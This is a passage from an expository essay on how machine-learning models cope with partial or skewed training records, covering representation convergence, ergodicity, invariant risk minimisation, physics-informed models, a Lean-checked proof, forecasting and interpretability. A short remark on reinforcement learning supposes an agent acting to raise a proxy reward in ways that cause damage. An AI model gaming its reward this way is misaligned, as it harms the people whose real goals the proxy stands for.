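Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that "understanding" covers several abilities, such as using the word "door" correctly in sentences, pointing to a door, and realising that a person who calls out "door!" with their arms full wants help. A language model could have the first ability without the others. They also change the story so that the octopus taps a transatlantic internet cable and reads everything that passes through it for 20 years. It would then have seen many descriptions of bears, sticks and animal attacks, and might well give a sensible answer. They accept that it still could not recognise a bear or pick up a stick.

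Today's language models answer such questions easily, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what a system can say after reading enough text, though the octopus in the original had read only two people's messages. The wider claim about meaning is harder to test because it depends partly on how one defines the word. If meaning requires a link to objects or intentions outside the text, a model trained on text alone lacks it by definition. For what records can teach, it matters more that text contains descriptions of the world, including what happened when somebody acted, as in the report of a trial of the supplement.

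Those descriptions are a skewed sample because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what their readers already know, which researchers call reporting bias. Suppose that 1 sheep in 100 is black, and that writers mention the colour of half the black sheep they write about but only 1 per cent of the white ones. Of every 1,000 sheep in the text, about 5 will be described as black and 10 as white, so a third of the sheep with a stated colour will be black. Collecting more text would not change that proportion. A reader can correct for this bias using a general statement, such as an encyclopedia's remark that most sheep are white, but some facts are so obvious that few people state them.

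### Do different records lead to the same model?

Photographs show the colour of a sheep whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning, but they leave out other things, such as what the sheep is called. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) suggests that these differences matter less as models improve, because networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. If that were right, it would be a strong reply to the argument from partial records, because very different partial records would lead to the same model.

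Their evidence comes from comparing representations. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. The numbers in two networks do not correspond to each other, so the researchers compare which items are close together. They take a set of photographs with captions, give the photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model, and find the $k$ items nearest to each item in both. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the overlap for $n$ items is

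$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and $k=10$, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01. The overlap rose with the ability of the language model but was never large. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135, which means that on average between one and two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both.

They also reported a weaker rise in a global measure called CKA, which compares the similarities among all the items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher CKA scores for reasons unrelated to shared structure. These networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more similarity by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all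 pairs of layers, so a chance match is more likely.

To remove these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and recalculated the whole score, including the choice of layers. After many shuffles they took a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores would exceed, and replaced each real score $s$ above it with

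$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Scores below $\tau$ became zero. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

This may understate global agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can reverse a trend when researchers apply it to the best match among layers. In one family of language models, the rank correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. Two of the families, including the one in this example, had only three model sizes, so these correlations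 are rough, and it remains unclear whether models converge globally.

### What happens with 15 million items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour overlap. Among 1,024 items, two models may both place one car closest to another because there are no other cars. With millions of items, the image model's closest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the set to 15 million items, the overlap for that typical pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items, which is still far more than chance would give. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets.

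The ten nearest items make up about 1 per cent of a set of 1,024, but less than a millionth of a set of 15 million. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the measure, since a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as the set grows. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap was stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. Shi and colleagues measured how quickly the overlap falls with ten neighbours, on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. The table converts their median results into the share of the overlap that remains when the set becomes ten times larger.

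| Pair of models | Share of overlap remaining |
|---|---|
| Same language model, trained from different random seeds | 98% |
| Two image models | 62% |
| Image model and language model | 27% |
| Overlap by chance only | 10% |

The two groups largely agree about what the measure does. When the overlap falls, image and language models still clearly share a good deal at a coarse scale. But the fall is not automatic, because two copies of one language model lose hardly any overlap. Image and language models therefore do differ in fine detail, and a claim that they are converging on one model of reality has to account for that difference.

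Some of the disagreement comes from what captions leave out. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of different lengths for a set of photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between the language models and the image models, as one would expect if ordinary captions omit visible details, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the items by similarity, agreement levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two image models. Further description would apparently not remove the remaining disagreement, at least for these models.

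The increase in overlap with ability may also be levelling off. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, newer language models did not show the higher overlap expected from the earlier trend, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

Even complete agreement between models would not establish what their internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light, the state might represent dogs, or it might represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Finding the same state in a second system would not settle which, because the second system might make the same mistake. Landau and Keren suggest studying how a system uses its internal states to succeed or fail at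 a task.

Models can also agree and be wrong when their training data share the same gaps. People chose what to photograph and put online, so the photographs and captions in these sets both leave out whatever nobody thought worth a picture. Similarly, an image model trained on X-rays of adults and a language model trained on the matching reports could agree perfectly and both be wrong about infants.

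### Language models with bodies

Having a model act is a more direct test of what it has learned. Sahlgren and Carlsson thought that a language model could not carry out an instruction in the world by itself and would need motor skills from elsewhere. Anthropic found much the same when it connected language models to robots. The models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the body. This is roughly what reporting bias would predict, since people often write about where they walked but hardly ever about how their joints moved.

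The essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that the models take a long time to think between commands, so speed may be part of the problem too. The successes also don't show that text alone would have been enough, because such models grew out of language models but now handle other kinds of data as well.

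## How models get information their records lack

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that where human behaviour is involved, no amount of extra information can make up for what a record leaves out. They write that people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", so nobody can draw an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces, and good results on past data will never guarantee good results later.

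### One coin from a mixed bag

A process is stationary if the probability of each pattern doesn't depend on when one starts watching. It is ergodic if each pattern also has the same long-run frequency in every run. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) gives precise definitions of both terms and a theorem that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones.

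Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. Before the draw, every toss has a 50 per cent chance of heads, so the process is stationary. It is not ergodic, because the long-run frequency of heads is 90 per cent in some runs and 10 per cent in others, rather than 50 per cent in all of them.

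Past flips are still an excellent guide to future ones. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind of coin over the second by nine. After three heads in a row the odds are 729 to 1, and the chance of another head is just under 90 per cent.

The same holds for far more complicated processes. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, start with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the right forecast for the next toss is

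$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

which approaches the coin's true bias. They then prove that something similar happens for every stationary process. As observations accumulate, a forecaster who updates by the rules of probability comes to predict the near future about as well as someone who knew the long-run frequencies from the start, except in rare periods.

*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) extends this to the guarantees behind empirical risk minimisation. If a certain number of examples is enough to learn from each kind of coin, the same number is enough when nobody knows which kind came out of the bag. This is because all the tosses come from one coin, and the learner only has to do well on later tosses of that coin.

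Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble described by Ole Peters, is also easy to learn. Each coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player gets poorer. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting wealth, while the typical player has about half a per cent of it left. Anyone who had watched a few hundred rounds could work out the odds and the multipliers and decide not to play. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems hard to learn.

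### When the process itself changes

The essay infers from "the process is non-ergodic" that "the distribution in use differs from the training distribution", but the coin example shows that the second does not follow from the first. The missing condition is change. The forecasts would go wrong if someone secretly swapped the coin.

Change does not always prevent learning either. A cup of coffee cools and never warms up again, so its temperature is not stationary, but a simple law describes how it cools. To rule out learning, Landgrebe and Smith need changes that follow no rule anyone could find in past data. They offer reasons to expect such changes. Complex systems evolve and depend on their context, and even the list of quantities needed to describe them may change. People in a conversation, for instance, keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions.

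No method can cope with every kind of change. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process ... is impossible*, show that no single predictor succeeds on all the processes for which some stationary predictor would eventually be accurate. But like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result is about a whole class of processes, so it does not establish whether hospital admissions or conversations in particular can be predicted.

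Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, a finite system with limited experience can cope with them, and the case against machines has to rest on the separate claim that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of what the brain does. They accept that a computer could in principle simulate a brain from its equations and the initial state of its roughly $10^{26}$ particles, but think nobody could ever obtain these. Even if they are right, a machine might cope with change without simulating a brain.

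Non-ergodicity causes trouble when someone learns from one coin and bets on another. A person who has tossed a coin a million times and found that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time still knows nothing about the next coin from the bag. A model trained at one hospital and used at another is in much the same position, and the natural remedy is to train it on data from several hospitals.

### Records from several places

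Comparing records from several places can expose a shortcut. Suppose haze on a film matches the diagnosis 75 per cent of the time at every hospital, while a stamp on the film matches it 90 per cent of the time at hospital A, 80 per cent at B and 10 per cent at C. Across equal numbers of films from A and B, the stamp matches the diagnosis 85 per cent of the time, so a model trained on those films in the ordinary way will rely on the stamp and fail at C. But the stamp's reliability already differs between A and B, which is a warning that it may be unreliable elsewhere.

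Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation. It splits a model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features from the input and a part $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ (here, a hospital), the method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every } e$$

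The best estimate for a stamped film is 90 per cent at A and 80 per cent at B, so no single $w$ is best at both, and the stamp fails the condition. The haze meets the condition, and the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) connects features like it, which are reliable in any context, with the causal structure of the data.

The full problem is too hard to solve for large networks, so developers replace the condition with a penalty that grows with how much a small change in $w$ could reduce the error in each environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this practical version can miss obvious invariances even in very simple problems, and can be less accurate in new environments than plain training. It is also very sensitive to sampling. With a few hundred films from each hospital, even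 the haze would appear slightly more reliable at one than at the other.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reports that a classifier can come extremely close to satisfying the method's requirements and still rely on misleading features for most test cases, which makes it worse than chance in places unlike those it trained on.

In small tests with artificially coloured digits, reported in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), plain training had a loss of 0.36 on the training environments and 1.44 on the test environment. Always answering "50 per cent" gives a loss of 0.69, so the model would have done better on the test environment by ignoring its input. The standard form of invariant risk minimisation had a loss of 0.69 in both, which suggests that it ignored the useful feature as well as the misleading one. The paper's alternative method had a loss of 0.64 on the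 test environment, close to the 0.58 of an ideal reference model.

On realistic data the gains have mostly disappeared. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons as showing that no current algorithm for out-of-distribution generalisation significantly improves on empirical risk minimisation. These algorithms include methods that optimise for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, which tend to be too pessimistic.

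That result counts against the special methods but hardly against collecting varied records, which also help plain training. FourCastNet predicted strong Pacific cyclones much better when its training data included strong Atlantic ones. But varied records can expose a link only if the link differs between them. If the stamp had matched the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time at both A and B, comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

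### Physics built into the model

A known law lets a model predict what happens where there are no readings. In a room at 20 degrees, the coffee from the earlier example cools from 80 degrees to about 56 in ten minutes, when the readings end. A straight line through the first and last readings predicts −62 degrees after an hour. Under the law of cooling, the temperature falls at a rate proportional to its difference from room temperature, which gives 23 degrees.

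Developers can teach a network this law by adding a second term to its loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(t_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f'(s_j)+k\,(f(s_j)-20)\big)^2$$

The first sum measures how far the network's curve is from the readings $y_i$. The second measures how far the curve departs from the law at the times $s_j$, where $k$ is the rate of cooling and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the second sum needs no readings, the developer can set the times $s_j$ as far past the tenth minute as they like.

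A penalty only discourages the network from breaking a physical law. A stricter approach is to design the network so that it can only represent rules that obey the law, as encoding $x$ as a point on a circle forced the predicted wave to repeat. Developers can also keep the same network and choose training data that reflect the physics.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies that used physics-informed machine learning to detect faults in machines or predict when they will fail. Adding physical knowledge consistently improved predictions compared with conventional methods. However, most of the studies concerned lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and the solutions were usually specific to one problem. Physics-informed models are also supposed to have other advantages over purely data-driven ones, such as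 better generalisation and interpretability, but the review found too little evidence for some of these claims. Better predictions for a held-out battery from the same laboratory do not show that a model will work for a battery in a truck in winter.

The extra information is only as accurate as the law and the conditions attached to it. If someone puts the cup on a hotplate after half an hour, the penalty will push the network towards the wrong curve. Many of the subjects in which partial records do the most harm, such as who repays a loan, have no comparable law to build in.

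### Simulated cases

A simulator can turn partial knowledge into as many examples as a developer wants, including events too rare or dangerous to record. Braun and colleagues note that machine-failure data are sparse because catastrophic failures seldom happen. An engineer with a good model of a gearbox can simulate a cracked tooth a thousand times. Similarly, a physics-based weather model could generate the strong cyclones missing from FourCastNet's training data.

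A simulator cannot supply a fact its builders did not know. In the epidemic example, a developer might set the infectious period to one day and train a model on a million simulated epidemics. The model would predict a small peak with high confidence, even though the early case counts fit an infectious period of 20 days, and a far larger peak, equally well.

Varying whatever is unknown is safer. If the simulated epidemics cover periods from one to 20 days, the model can at least learn that early counts leave the peak uncertain. This only works for unknowns that somebody thought to vary. If nobody in the simulation changes their behaviour when they hear about an epidemic, every example it produces will have the same omission.

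### Experiments and chosen samples

When nobody knows the missing fact, someone has to collect new data to find it. An experiment can distinguish between explanations that observation alone cannot, and a few measurements outside the range of the existing records can be more useful than many within it.

Choosing whom to measure can save a lot of work. If edema appears in 2 per cent of a hospital's X-rays, staff would have to label about 5,000 random films to find 100 with edema. On a heart-failure ward where 40 per cent of patients have it, they would need to label only about 250. But those patients may be sicker than most and their edema easier to see, so the network's detection rate on the ward could be higher than it would be elsewhere. A targeted sample is still a partial record, but its gaps are easier to allow for because the people who chose it know how they chose it.

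Labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled cases. One method uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90 per cent of held-out X-ray films, researchers find the level that its confidence exceeds on 90 per cent of those films. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 70 per cent of films at the new hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 70 per cent.

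Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 collections of new data. Most worked well on artificially degraded images but generally failed on natural shifts. Concept shift is the clearest case in which they must fail. If doctors at two hospitals follow different conventions for writing "edema", the films can still be identical. The model would then be equally confident at both, and the methods would give the same estimate however much the model's accuracy differed.

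Experiments have limits too. Researchers cannot randomise a recession, and they cannot ethically withhold a treatment that works. A trial's results may not hold for other people or at other times. Whoever runs an experiment also has to know what to try, which was the weak point of the language models that Chen and colleagues gave 15 experiments each.

### Learning by acting

A system that acts and observes the results keeps getting new information without waiting for a researcher to design a study. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning this way will become the main source of progress in AI. They think text written by people can improve a system only up to a point, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards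 based on measured effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of the output.

Continuous feedback is the most direct way to handle a changing process. Suppose that after 1,000 tosses of the 90 per cent coin, someone swaps it for the 10 per cent coin. A hundred tosses later, the share of heads over the whole record is still about 83 per cent. A learner that uses only the last 50 tosses will have an estimate close to 10 per cent. A model frozen before the swap will keep predicting heads. But if someone swaps the coin every five tosses, a window of 50 is useless, so the method depends on feedback arriving faster than the world changes.

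In medicine, feedback is often slow. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, an agent must wait that long to learn how today's decision turned out, and it learns only about the treatment it chose. It may also harm patients while it learns.

The reward may also be only a proxy for the goal. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system meant to improve someone's fitness could take its reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. These measure the world, but they are proxies for fitness, just as the cost of care was a proxy for need at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An agent that acts to raise a proxy may do more damage than a model that only predicts it.

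Most of these problems don't arise in mathematics. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The feedback was immediate, failed attempts hurt nobody, and the developers rewarded the result they actually wanted.

### A proof with 17 million lines

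The most striking result of this approach so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, instead of an ordinary paper.

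Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
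- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the code is the same as the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written by different people.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

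Several checkers are better than one because checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, including some in the core of Lean. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The month before, OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 of its new theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.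 Some statements are also very long. The one for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

### Why a checker adds what a record cannot

A record contains answers to questions that people have already settled. A proof checker can check a proof of any statement written in its language, whether or not the statement resembles anything on record. It uses only the rules of logic, so its results don't depend on new problems coming from the same distribution as old ones.

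This makes even an unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has one chance in 1,000 of being right, independently of the others. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

and the checker will find it. A developer can then add that proof to the training data, so the next attempts start from a better position. Without a checker, the correct proof would be lost among thousands of wrong ones.

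Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on strings of words or symbols that their training data did not contain. No record contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that prediction has failed at least in mathematics. They could fairly reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations capture, and that it doesn't change while people study it.

The advantage shrinks quickly when the checker makes mistakes. In the same example, let it also accept 1 per cent of the wrong attempts. Then the share of accepted attempts that are right is

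$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.01}\approx 0.09$$

so ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong. Software is in between, because a program can run tests on new code, but the tests may be faulty. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit by OpenAI of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

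Doctors have no equivalent of Lean, because no set of rules determines whether a particular patient will recover on a drug. A doctor who waits to see the result learns what happened with the drug but not what would have happened without it. A computer could prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the heart, but the theorem would apply to the patient only if the model described the patient accurately, and checking that requires measurements of patients.

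Markets produce many outcomes quickly, and a trading program can test a million strategies on past prices in a day. But past prices are a fixed record, and some of the million strategies will fit it by luck. The program can distinguish these from good strategies only by testing them on later prices, which arrive one day at a time and may change in response to its own trades.

### Open-ended work and forecasting

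Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. One test is how well models do work that no program can grade. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average in the October 2026 round. They also note that benchmarks often consist of easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

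In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference matters here because a system that can't recognise a better answer gains little from producing many. However, the tasks all came from one organisation, and Fable 5.2 still did fairly well, scoring 82 per cent.

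Forecasting tests models directly on a changing world, because nobody knows the answers when the questions come out. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance ($p=0.935$). Professionals still held the top four individual places, but their number in the top ten fell from nine to six in a season.

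Bots of this kind typically search for recent news before they answer, so they do not rely only on their training data. The result doesn't show that either team is good at predicting unprecedented events, since two teams that miss the same surprises can still tie. But it counts somewhat against the claim that people can cope with a changing world in a way that machines cannot, because many forecasting questions depend on what people will decide to do.

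## Whether explaining a model makes up for a partial record

When nobody can run an experiment or wait for feedback, people may still know some of what a record lacks. A nurse, for example, may know why a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am. The main argument for explainability when records are partial is that people can use such knowledge to correct a model only if they can find out what rule it follows. A sound rule and a shortcut can have the same score on held-out data, but people who know the subject could often tell them apart if they saw them, so someone should be able to see the rule when a model is used for serious decisions.

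### Where the demand comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when the problem is incompletely stated. A developer can tell a computer to minimise errors, but cannot list every way a self-driving car might fail or write down everything people mean by "fair". Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which a statistician can calculate. A lender with only a few loans on file faces uncertainty, while a lender that trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it on everyone faces incompleteness, because the size of the bias is unknown. They also think that many systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because their mistakes are harmless or because people have studied and tested them thoroughly.

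Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for explanations of models because of a gap between what training aims at, a good test score, and what matters when people use the model. If trusting a model only meant expecting it to perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust without an explanation. People who still ask for one must want something the score leaves out. Lipton also distinguishes models whose workings a person can follow from post hoc explanations, which come after a model is trained and may not show how it works. A heat map that marks the important parts of an X-ray is an example of a post hoc explanation.

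Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should instead build inherently interpretable models, which people can read from the start. Underspecification may make this easier, because if many models score about equally well, one of them might be simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists studying this set of good models, called the Rashomon set, among ten open challenges.

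### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models began in the mid-1990s with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. A third method was less accurate than the networks but expressed what it had learned as rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

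The rule was true of the records. Doctors thought patients with asthma were in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that made the risk low.

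A held-out test could not have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks, too, had learned to treat asthma as protective. They knew ways to correct a network for asthma but could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model also treated asthma as protective, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

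Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, of whom 11 per cent died. They fitted a type of model called a GA2M. If $p$ is a patient's risk of death, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a chart for a pair of facts. The researchers included only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could read the whole model as 56 graphs. For example, a fever above 41.5 degrees adds at least one point to the total, and one point would raise a risk of 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. On this dataset, the readable model performed slightly better than two standard alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

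The GA2M had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the last two patterns have the same cause as the first, which is earlier and more aggressive care. The team in the 1990s had missed those two because they saw only the patterns that the rule-based method happened to express.

The graphs also exposed a gap in the record. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, so the researchers looked into it and found that 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of 0 on file and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as 0.

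### What the doctors had to know

To see that the asthma rule was dangerous, the doctors needed to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse and that patients with asthma get faster and more intensive care. They also needed to know how the model would be used. The asthma pattern is dangerous for the hospital, but Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

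The graph showed the doctors where the model was wrong for their purpose, but it did not give them the right value. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. How much it should raise the risk depends on what happens to patients with asthma who don't receive intensive treatment, and it would be unethical to withhold treatment to find out. The new value therefore has to come from the doctors' judgement. Held-out records cannot confirm it, because asthma goes with a lower risk in those records too, and the corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them.

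Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. This is probably because the model would learn part of the pattern from related entries, such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it.

Even the experts were unsure how to interpret some curves. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect changes in health insurance and activity after retirement. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the model. A doctor would delete some real discoveries by removing every surprising pattern, and would leave in some shortcuts by keeping every pattern that has a plausible explanation.

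Someone could also have found the asthma pattern without explaining any model, by comparing death rates for patients with and without each condition. Caruana says the problem was in the data, not the machine learning. The GA2M still had an advantage over a table of death rates, because it separates each condition's effect from the effects of the others and shows how much each one affects the predictions.

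### Finding a shortcut nobody expects

An image has no labelled entries such as "asthma", so people who want to inspect an image classifier usually rely on post hoc explanations. Some of these explanations have revealed flaws. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output, to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The flaw is easy to see once the snow is highlighted.

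It is harder to know whether such methods work when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes to the training images for one class, or blurred the background. They kept a network as a "shortcut model" if adding the planted signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as a "normal model" if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

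They then used four methods to produce heat maps for the two kinds of model, and compared the maps with a measure of visual similarity. Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table shows how closely the heat maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Each range covers the scores from all four methods.

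| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but often also when a model did not use it. For dogs, the simplest method gave the normal model a higher score (0.76) than the shortcut model (0.71). Someone who trusted these maps would often have rejected a sound model. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

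An inspector who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images of hands, the similarity between the shortcut model's heat maps and the normal model's was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. That seems right for the fourth method, but the other three gave clearly different maps for the two models. It is hard to tell whether the shortcut caused this difference or it was noise, unless we know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

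The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or the output of TCAV, which estimates how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named.

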